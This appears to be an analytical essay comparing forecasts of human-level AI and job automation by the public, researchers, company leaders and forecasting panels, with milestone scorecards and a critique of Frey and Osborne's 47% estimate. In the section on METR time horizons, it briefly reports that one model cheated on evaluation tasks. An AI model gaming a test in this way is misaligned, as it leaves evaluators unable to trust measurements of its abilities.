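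Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. A simple experiment would put the Sentience Institute's bare question to LEAP's public panel, and LEAP's AGI question to a fresh sample of ordinary people. If LEAP's panel also said two years, the wording would be responsible. If the fresh sample gave a date in the 2050s, that would also point to the wording, but an answer of 2030 would suggest that the difference between LEAP's panellists and ordinary people matters more.

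Part of the gap has closed because the conference authors brought forward their date for machines doing every task, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, finds that every group of experts it covers has shortened its estimates in recent years. It also concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

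The gap would have shrunk even if the public had kept thinking human-level AI was the same number of years away. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's fitted curve for Americans reached 50% in 2026, eight years ahead. If the public still thought it was eight years away in 2026, its date would now be 2034. That is eight years before the researchers' date of 2042, down from a gap of 35 years. The public's date would have moved later because time had passed, while the researchers' date moved earlier.

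That narrowing is too small to reverse the gap, so it can't explain LEAP's results by itself. On measurable questions, the public in LEAP gives lower forecasts than experts who saw the same wording and background figures. On the date of human-level AI, the evidence comes from a panel that has not published the public's answer and from polls whose respondents may understand the wording differently. The old gap no longer seems to hold for specific forecasts about AI, and nobody knows whether it still holds for AGI.

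### The company leaders

The people who run AI companies give much earlier dates than most experts do. Only the public's answers to loosely worded polls are as early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* collected the company leaders' statements to compare them with its own forecasts.

| Leader | Date of statement | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and perhaps than all people by 2027 or 2028 |
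| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something that could reasonably be called AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five |

Even the four differ widely, with forecasts ranging from one year ahead to ten. *Situational Awareness* (2026), which scores a 2024 essay of the same name by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, includes a table of more recent forecasts. In that table, Musk expects AGI by the end of 2026, a year later than his earlier date for AI outdoing any single person, and Hassabis gives about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

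Hassabis's forecast is the easiest to compare with LEAP's because he gave a probability for AGI itself. He sees a 50% chance by 2030, while the median LEAP expert's answers imply a 20% chance by 2039. He defines AGI as AI that shows all the cognitive abilities people have, which sounds at least as demanding as LEAP's definition, so the definitions are unlikely to explain why his date is so much earlier. Musk gave a probability of about 100%, but for AI exceeding the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Altman said only "probably", which could mean anything from a little over 50% to 90% or more.

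Some LEAP panellists gave written reasons for expecting slower change. One said that major systems take longer than four or five years to change radically, because unexpected barriers appear. Another argued that speeding up one part of an economy makes its slowest part more important. If shipping increased dramatically, a blockage in the Suez Canal would cost far more than it does now, and there may be thousands of similar bottlenecks that nobody will notice until everything around them speeds up.

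These are good reasons to expect AI to transform an economy slowly, but weaker reasons to expect the technology itself to arrive late. A leader who says AI will soon beat almost everyone at almost everything and an economist who says offices will look much the same in 2030 could both be right. For its scenario question, LEAP told respondents to consider only what AI could do, but some still cited barriers to its use in their explanations.

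Company leaders might also know more than the panel, because they see models before outsiders do and can watch results improve during training. But they also have reasons to sound confident, since their companies need investors and recruits who believe a major advance is close. Either could explain an early date, and which one does can't be determined from their statements alone.

The leaders of AI companies may be more optimistic than their own staff, but LEAP has relatively few forecasts from the staff closest to the newest models. The institute compared the panel's four kinds of expert, one of them industry staff, on every question with a clear direction. It found a significant difference in only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. However, only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and people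 from the leading labs were much less likely to take part than the others who were invited.

People who forecast as a hobby or a profession fall between the leaders and the panel. As of February 2026, about 2,000 Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to the table in *Situational Awareness*. Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030.

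The post concludes that "expert medians" have moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years, but it compares two different groups. The 2060 date matches the one conference authors gave in the 2019 and 2022 surveys, while 2033 matches the one from Metaculus, whose forecasters are volunteers. The conference authors' date has since moved to 2042. About 18 of the 27 years therefore reflect a change in the conference authors' forecast, and the other nine come from asking different people.

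## Whose forecasts have held up better so far?

Most forecast dates for human-level AI are too far ahead to check. But some surveys also asked when AI would manage narrower tasks, such as writing a short program or folding a shirt. The forecast dates for many of these *milestones* have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened. A group that did well on milestones may still be wrong about human-level AI.

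### Tasks that have come due

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. The researchers gave AI at least an even chance of doing 20 of them within ten years, a period that ended in summer 2026. The 2022 and 2023 surveys repeated the tasks, and the 2023 survey added seven more. The table shows six of the 39 tasks and the year by which researchers gave AI an even chance of doing each.

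| Task | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 (2016 survey), about 2027 (2022 survey), 2025 (2023 survey) | Done in 2023 or 2024 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 (2016 survey) | Done by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for students | 2050 (2016 survey) | Done by September 2026 at the latest |
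| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human help | Later than 2047 (2023 survey) | An AI model and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 (2016 survey) | Not done by 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set with an ordinary robot | 2024 (2016 survey) | Not done by 2024 |

The Python forecasts became less accurate between 2016 and 2022, then improved. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps write such code in 2023 and certainly could by 2024, so the 2016 forecasts were about right. The forecasts from the summer of 2022, made only a year or two before AI could do it, were about three years too late. In the 2023 survey, which followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers gave earlier dates than the year before for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later dates for 11, but the average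 date moved only one year earlier.

Researchers made their largest errors in mathematics. Their Putnam forecast was at least 24 years too late. In the 2023 survey, they expected machines to do every task by 2047 and AI to solve a famous open problem even later. These forecasts are consistent, because a machine could match every human worker and still fail on a problem none of them had solved. The open-problem forecast looks about two decades too late, even if a strict judge might want a proof with no mathematician involved.

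By contrast, researchers expected robots to progress faster than they did. Of the 20 tasks that researchers in 2016 expected AI to be able to do within ten years, only folding laundry and assembling LEGO sets required handling objects, and robots missed the predicted dates for both. In 2023, researchers still thought a robot that could fold laundry was some way off, though probably less than ten years.

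80,000 Hours concludes that researchers' estimates have historically been too pessimistic. That is fair for code, essays and mathematics, but the laundry forecast was too optimistic.

Grace and colleagues report that researchers, when asked again about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, gave later dates for 15. This suggests that researchers are too optimistic much more often than too pessimistic, but part of the shift comes from the survey's wording, which asks how many years away a task is and so rules out dates in the past. In 2016, for example, researchers expected a program to play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players by 2019. By 2022, they could only give a later date, even if a program had already done it.

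### Mathematics

LEAP's panel made its forecasts more recently, and the public answered some of the same questions. In 2025 the panel forecast AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports median forecasts for 2030 of 75% among experts and 50% among the public. About 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90%.

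OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level. LEAP had asked about Tiers 1 to 3, so this is indirect evidence, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would very probably score above 75% on the easier ones. Both groups therefore seem to have underestimated progress, and the public was further off than the experts.

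The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed these seven problems in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one when LEAP asked. The median expert said 60%. A quarter said more than 81%, and another quarter less than 30%.

The Riemann hypothesis is on the list. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought a proof was probably not close. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it in November 2026, with a computer-checkable version in the proof language Lean. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

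To score a forecast of a yes-or-no event, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The event has happened, so the median expert's 60% scores 0.16, an expert who said 81% scores about 0.04, and one who said 30% scores 0.49. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25.

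The median expert therefore did better than a coin toss, but the question was a lenient test of timing. An expert who expected the proof in 2039 and one who expected it in 2026 could both have answered 60%. The score can't show whether nearly everyone on the panel expected the proof later than it came.

### Software tasks measured in hours

LEAP's software questions used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that links the time people needed to the model's chance of success, and finds the task length at which that chance is 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's 80% time horizon. The horizon is based on how long people take, so a model with a three-hour horizon may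 need only a few minutes to do a three-hour task.

When LEAP asked its questions in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that more than seven months of the year remained.

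In early October this was still METR's highest published 80% figure, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on METR's measurements. If it were still the highest at the end of December, the public's forecast would be the closest, by minutes. But METR's range for the figure is 1.6 to 6.7 hours, which includes all three forecasts. METR had also not published 80% figures for the newer models.

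These models are hard to measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks METR used for Mythos Preview take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR also couldn't get a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

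The forecasts can also be compared with the recent trend. On METR's figures, horizons have recently doubled about every 129 days, and the 80% horizon has followed much the same trend as the 50% one. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in February 2026 would grow to about 8 hours by the end of December, and Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April would grow to about 13. These extrapolations suggest that all three groups forecast less than half of the true horizon for the end of 2026. They also suggest that AI may reach 8 hours years before any of the groups expected, with superforecasters the closest and the public the furthest off.

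The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months. That was the average rate from 2019 to 2025, so they may have relied on the long-run trend even though the recent trend was much steeper.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she says she forecast in January that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) warns in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact.

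METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Has the public's 2026 arrived?

The curve that Zhang and Dafoe fitted to the American public's 2018 forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2026 machines would be better than the median person at almost all the tasks that were economically relevant in 2018. With less than a month of 2026 left, such machines do not exist, although AI now does better than most people at a wide range of computer work.

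The best recent test of AI on office work is *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI ability.

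This result is weak evidence about the public's forecast, because most people could not do Epoch's work either. A model can fail to match a specialist researcher and still beat the median person at the same task. The test is more relevant to LEAP's definition of AGI, which compares machines with top professionals.

Records from inside the companies also show AI doing less on everyday work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with data on how staff at Google and OpenAI use their own companies' models. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Some of the difference arises because METR times its tasks with people who are new to each project, and an expert in the field might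 be up to ten times faster.

METR says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. Its test tasks come mostly from software and closely related fields, and they have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Most jobs involve working with other people and goals that are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a less well-defined task from METR's latest tests, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

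Physical work is further from meeting the 2018 definition. Thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's description of robots solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture under Fable 5.2's control. The model also beat most purpose-built systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. If that rate applies to each part, the robot gets 40 of every 1,000 wrong.

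These are real advances, especially since Fable 5.2 had no specific training for some of the tasks. But the median person can also cook a meal, clean a bathroom, help an elderly relative out of bed and fold the laundry. A definition that covers almost all economically relevant tasks has to include much work of this kind.

The public's date has therefore almost certainly passed without human-level AI, but a 50% date of 2026 leaves a 50% chance that it will come later, so this does not make the forecast a bad one. When Zhang and Dafoe asked directly about 2028, the median answer was also about 50%. That answer will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not human-level AI has arrived by the end of that year. An answer of 10% will get a much better score of 0.01 if it has not arrived, and 0.81 if it has.

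The early years of the researchers' forecasts have also passed without HLMI. In 2016 they gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so they thought it probably would not. This single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was too high or too low.

Some company leaders made bolder forecasts, so their errors are easier to see. Musk forecast AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and that did not happen. 80,000 Hours still ranks the leaders among the people who have been most right about recent progress, though it says they have been too optimistic.

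Superforecasters, who probably came closest of LEAP's three groups on software, did less well in an earlier tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. One question asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions, including passing a two-hour test in which a questioner tries to tell it from a human. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046, according to a post the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. That question is still open, but 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of computing power for training AI have already proved wrong.

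### Why milestones don't decide the end point

HLMI requires machines to do every task, or nearly every task, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest. Suppose researchers forecast when AI will be able to do each of 39 tasks, and it manages 38 of them ten years earlier than forecast but folding laundry ten years later. The forecasts were too late for 38 tasks, but machines can't do all 39 until they can fold laundry, and the forecast for that was too early.

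The milestones are also unrepresentative of human work. Survey questions need tasks with clear results, so that people can later agree on whether AI has done them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, needs clear results too, and it has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes years to confirm, such as in choosing a new direction for research. Tasks that make good survey questions therefore tend to be ones that AI learns early, and a group that expected rapid progress on them may have been right about work that is unusually easy for AI.

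However, early success in code and mathematics could speed up progress on everything else, because both are tools for building AI. According to Naam, METR estimates that Anthropic's internal measure of its models' ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, misjudging the mathematics milestones was a more serious error than misjudging the laundry milestone, because progress in mathematics could bring the laundry milestone forward.

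The American public could still turn out closer than the researchers, despite having worse reasons for its forecast. In 2018 the public's 50% date for HLMI was 2026, while the researchers' 2016 survey gave 2061, so the public's date will be closer if HLMI arrives before the middle of 2043. Researchers' most recent date is 2042, which is 16 years from the public's 2018 date and 19 from the researchers' 2016 date. If HLMI arrives in 2050, LEAP's median date for AGI, the 2016 researchers will be much closer. Walsh's readers and AI experts, who said 2039 and 2061, would each be 11 years out. These comparisons are rough because the surveys use different definitions, but experts' current forecasts no longer clearly favour the late dates that experts used to give.

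The public's forecasts could turn out to be nearer the true date without the public having understood AI better. For example, a hypothetical reader of Walsh's poker article might have decided in 2017 that a machine that can bluff will soon be able to do anything, and so forecast 2035. If HLMI arrives in 2035 because of language models trained on text from the internet, that date will be exactly right, although bluffing had nothing to do with it. A roboticist who forecast 2065 because robot hands were clumsy would then be 30 years out, although clumsy hands really did hold robots back.

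A correct date that rests on a bad argument is a poor reason to trust the same person's next forecast. Forecasts of milestones are a better guide, because there are many of them and some come due every year. The public's record on these is still very short. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave no dates for narrow tasks, and Walsh asked his readers about 70 occupations over a 20-year period that ends in 2037. In LEAP, which began in 2025, the public was further off than experts on FrontierMath and probably on 8-hour software tasks, and it underestimated AI on both.

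## How does an expected date become a forecast of jobs at risk?

A forecast date for HLMI does not show how many jobs machines could take over before then. To estimate that number, somebody has to judge occupations one at a time. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford academics Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, is the best-known attempt. It estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk, the figure Walsh gave his readers. Walsh also took his 70 occupations from the paper, so his survey shows how people who expect HLMI at different dates judge the same jobs.

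### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop at Oxford, where they and a group of machine-learning researchers read job descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. For each job, they asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do the work, given enough data. They labelled an occupation automatable only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and they labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Of the 70 they labelled, 37 were automatable, including cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants, and 33 were not, including surgeons, clergy and waiters.

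They then trained a program to extend these judgments to 702 occupations. For each occupation it used nine O\*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne chose these because they thought machines would struggle for another decade or two with handling objects in cluttered places, with creative work and with social skills. From the 70 labelled occupations the program learned which combinations of ratings went with a 1. It then gave every occupation a number, f, and turned it into a probability:

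P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of about 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability was 70% or more. High-risk occupations employed 47% of the 138 million workers in their study, or about 65 million people. Medium-risk occupations employed 19% and low-risk ones 33%. Light-truck drivers and maids scored 69%, just below the cut-off, so none of them count towards the 47%.

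Frey and Osborne tested the program a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the labels and having it predict the other half. Its average score was 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but not that the labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged this, treating each label as an error-prone guess that nobody could check until machines had taken over the occupation.

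The program can correct a label that doesn't fit the pattern. The labellers gave waiters a 0, but the program gave them 94%. It gave surveyors, whom they had labelled 1, only 38%. Overall, seven of the 37 ones ended up below the 70% line and two of the 33 zeros above it. A mistake that all the labellers share is harder to correct, because it becomes part of the pattern. If everyone at the workshop was too hopeful about self-driving vehicles, for example, they would have given taxi drivers, bus drivers and couriers a 1 for the same bad reason. The program would then have given a high score to drivers of heavy trucks, whom nobody had labelled. (It gave them 79%.)

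The labellers could also underestimate what machines would be able to do. They expected creative work to resist automation, and the program gave writers a 4% chance of being automated, mathematicians 5% and developers of software applications 4%. Yet Frey and Osborne wrote that software engineering might soon be largely automatable. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that AI could automate nearly 75% of programming tasks. Fortune (2023) reports that after generative AI arrived, Frey and Osborne revisited their paper to ask whether they had underestimated its near-term effects.

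In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) also direct their main criticism at the hand labels, because calling a whole occupation automatable is a subjective judgment. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that experts may be too optimistic about AI, which would lead them to label too many occupations automatable. The number of labellers is also unclear. Walsh describes a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers, while Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, mention 70 machine-learning experts, possibly confusing them with the 70 labelled occupations.

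Other choices besides the labels also affect the result. A 2016 study by Arntz and colleagues took into account that people in the same occupation do different tasks, and put only 9% of American workers at high risk. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, think most of the difference comes from the statistical model. They surveyed 35 Austrian experts, 21 from machine learning and 14 from other industries, about Austria's 100 most common occupations. Models trained on yes-or-no labels put a much higher share of jobs at risk than a model trained on the experts' average opinion.

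Suppose six out of ten experts think machines could do a job. A group that has to agree on one label will probably write down 1, which hides the disagreement. The average of their answers is 0.6, below the 70% line for high risk. If many occupations are like this one, group labels can put most of them at high risk and averages none. The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, and in the Austrian data the yes-or-no model fitted significantly better.

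### The same 70 occupations in 2017

Walsh saw that the 47% estimate could be no more reliable than the labels it was based on, so he had much larger groups label the same occupations. The 2013 labeling question didn't mention a date, and Frey and Osborne added "perhaps a decade or two" when they interpreted the result. Walsh asked about a fixed period of two decades, ending in 2037.

| Group | People | Mean number at risk, out of 70 | 95% confidence interval | Median |
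|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 27.0–31.0 | 29 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 29.6–32.6 | 33 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 35.6–37.5 | 37 |

The means are 41%, 44% and 52% of the list. Walsh compared them with t-tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This probability was 9.6% for the two expert groups, so they may not differ at all. It was below 0.01% when the non-experts were compared with either expert group.

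The gap between AI experts and non-experts is modest, though very unlikely to be due to chance. Non-experts named 5.4 more occupations on average, but counts within each group typically varied by about 10 or 11 from the mean. If the counts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-expert would have named more occupations than a randomly chosen AI expert about 64% of the time.

The median non-expert named 37 occupations, the same number as the workshop. So the machine-learning researchers in Oxford gave a count closer to that of readers of a news website than to that of the AI researchers Walsh surveyed. The match may be partly chance, because the questions differed and were asked four years apart. Walsh also reports how many occupations people chose but not which ones, so two groups with the same total could have chosen quite different jobs.

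Walsh did not rerun the 47% calculation with his respondents' labels. If the share were proportional to the number of occupations labelled 1, the AI experts' labels would give about 40% and the roboticists' about 37%. The actual calculation isn't proportional, so these are only rough estimates. By these estimates, replacing the labellers would change the result by 7 to 10 percentage points, far less than the difference between 47% and 9%.

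### Why decades become a handful of occupations

Walsh found that people who gave a later 50% date for HLMI typically thought fewer occupations were at risk. He concluded that the experts' caution about HLMI could explain their caution about jobs. But the effect is small. The AI experts' date was 22 years later than the readers', and they thought 5.4 fewer occupations were at risk. The roboticists' date was 26 years later than the readers', and they thought 7.5 fewer were at risk. In both cases, that is roughly one fewer occupation for every four years of delay.

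This is partly because the two questions measure different things. Two invented respondents, Gil and Hana, each give a date by which machines will be able to do four jobs.

| Occupation | Gil | Hana |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 2028 | 2021 |
| Bus driver | 2036 | 2028 |
| Maid | 2045 | 2035 |
| Surgeon | 2080 | 2055 |

Gil and Hana's dates differ for every job, by up to 25 years, but their lists of jobs at risk by 2037 differ by only one job. Both list cashiers and bus drivers, Hana adds maids, and neither lists surgeons. A disagreement about surgeons can move the HLMI date by decades without changing the number of jobs at risk by 2037.

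The choice of occupations probably reduced the difference further. The 70 were the ones the labellers found easiest to judge, and people are likely to agree about data-entry clerks and surgeons whatever they think of AI. They might have disagreed more about the other 632.

The answers also imply that experts expected progress to slow down. HLMI in this survey meant machines that could do *most* professions. If the 70 occupations stood for all professions, "most" would mean more than 35. The non-experts named 36.5 for 2037, which fits well with their 50% date of 2039. The AI experts named 31.1 for 2037, about four short of half, but put their 50% date in 2061. On that reading, they expected machines to be able to do 31 of the occupations within twenty years, but to take another 24 years to manage four more.

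That would be odd unless the remaining occupations were much harder. Frey and Osborne expected something similar. They thought the probabilities could serve as a rough timeline, with a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, then a "technological plateau" until machines mastered the harder skills. But the respondents may also have taken "most" to mean far more than half, or called an occupation "at risk" when they thought machines would do it worse than a typical person. Either would widen the gap between the two answers even if automation didn't slow down.

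The survey can't show that a person's expected date affects how many jobs they mark as at risk. The date question came last, so someone who had just marked 45 jobs may have chosen an early date to be consistent. The ten occupations just before that question, including economists, bus drivers and maids, were the hardest to classify according to the 2013 scores, and they may have influenced the date too. A general enthusiasm for technology could also produce both an early date and a high count. Asking half of the respondents for the date first would have shown whether the order mattered, but not whether enthusiasm did.

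### Asking about tasks instead

Researchers can also ask experts directly what share of human work machines could do, without a list of occupations or a program to extend it. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee did this in the summer of 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They approached randomly chosen attendees at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses from 406 people. They defined human tasks as all the tasks people are currently paid to do, and explained that a system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

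The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. Individual answers ranged from almost none of the tasks to almost all of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do a given share of tasks at least as well as a typical person.

| Share of paid tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
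|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2023 | 2028 | 2046–2047 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 99% | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |

The median expert expected machines to go from being able to do half of all tasks to 90% in 15 years, then to take another 25 years to reach 99%. The date for 99%, 2068, is close to the dates Walsh's experts gave for HLMI, but the median expert thought machines would be able to do half of all paid work four decades earlier.

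Experts at different conferences also disagreed less about the nearer stages than about the end point. Attendees of the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others. The difference was clear for 90% of tasks (p = 0.002), but for 50% of tasks it was smaller and could more easily have been chance (p = 0.06).

The two surveys still seem far apart on how much work is at risk, but both could be right because one counts occupations and the other counts tasks. Walsh's experts put 41–44% of occupations at risk by 2037, while a straight line between the 2028 and 2043 dates in the table gives about 74% of tasks by then. Machines that could do 74% of all tasks might do 74% of the tasks in every job, and so no job completely, or every task in 74% of jobs and none in the rest, if jobs are of equal size. Most real cases would fall between these extremes, so a share of tasks can't be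 converted into a share of occupations without knowing how the tasks are spread across jobs.

Brandes and Wattenhofer tried to work in the other direction, from Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations to probabilities for tasks. They asked whether a score of 87% means that each task in a job is 87% automatable or that 87% of the tasks are completely automatable. Their program gave each task a probability so that the tasks in a job averaged to the job's score and similar tasks got similar probabilities. Nearly every task got a probability close to 0 or 1. For judges, who scored 40%, the program gave a 1 to writing decisions on cases and a 0 to researching legal issues and writing opinions on them, a split that is hard to believe.

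The method was more useful for finding odd scores. When Brandes and Wattenhofer left out a job's own score and estimated it from similar tasks in other jobs, the score for compensation and benefits managers fell from 96% to 9%. The score for supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6% to 83%, though Brandes and Wattenhofer thought the truth was in between. They also noticed that computer programmers scored 48% and application developers only 4%, although the two jobs have many related tasks.

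### What "at risk" leaves out

ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a post by an American technology-policy think tank, describes the 47% as an estimate of jobs that technology would "likely" eliminate within 20 years, and argues that the losses had not happened. Frey and Osborne had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they had also called high-scoring occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", so it is understandable that readers took the figure as a forecast.

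Stephany and Lorenz begin their list of limitations with cost. Eighteenth-century cotton makers, for example, mechanised first in Britain because wages there were high compared with the price of machines. Regulation and resistance are next on the list. In 2011 the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors opposed it. Stephany and Lorenz add that some bank customers will still prefer a person when a chatbot is good enough. For this reason they surveyed people from industry as well as machine-learning experts, who may know the technology well but know little about the customers.

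Frey and Osborne also counted only the jobs that existed in 2010. They left out new occupations and the possibility that workers would use the time a machine saves them for other tasks. Demand can also change. Suppose machines cut the labour needed to deliver a parcel by 40%, and cheaper delivery raises the number of parcels by half. The firm then needs 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as many workers as before, a loss of 10%. If the number of parcels instead rises by 80%, the firm needs 1.08 times as many workers and has to hire, even though the occupation is equally at risk in both cases.

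Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that their survey supports no conclusions about economic impact. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, published in April 2026, calls exposure to AI "too blunt a measure" for predicting which jobs will face disruption soon. Using a broader method, it estimates that 18% of American jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term.

Broady and colleagues compared the 2013 scores with changes in employment between 2019 and 2024. They had data for 70 occupations, which they chose from those where AI chatbots are most and least useful. These are not the same 70 occupations that the Oxford workshop labelled.

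| Score in 2013 | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% |

The low-risk group did best, as the scores would suggest, but the moderate group did worse than the high-risk group. That difference depends on one occupation, fashion and other models, which scored 98% and grew by 131%. Without it, the high-risk average would also be −6%. These are simple averages, so a tiny occupation counts as much as a huge one, and the period includes the pandemic. Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused any of the changes.

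An occupation's score is a poor guide to what happens to its jobs. Telemarketers, who had the highest score of all 702 occupations, lost 51% of their jobs, but industrial truck and tractor operators, whom the Oxford labellers had judged fully automatable in 2013, gained 28%.

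## Does disagreement about timing explain disagreement about employment?

In Walsh's survey, people who expected HLMI later also marked slightly fewer occupations as at risk, but he did not ask how many people would still be working. To learn how people's beliefs about AI's speed relate to their employment forecasts, researchers have to ask the same people about both. Karger and colleagues did this between October 2025 and February 2026 with economists, AI experts (policy researchers and AI company staff), superforecasters and members of the American public.

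The researchers wrote to 4,866 people to recruit their experts. Of these, 147 finished the questionnaire, and they kept the 121 who met their criteria. Only two of the 69 economists came from their list of Nobel laureates and other prominent names. Europeans and early-career economists were more willing to take part, so the team gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists.

### Three versions of 2030

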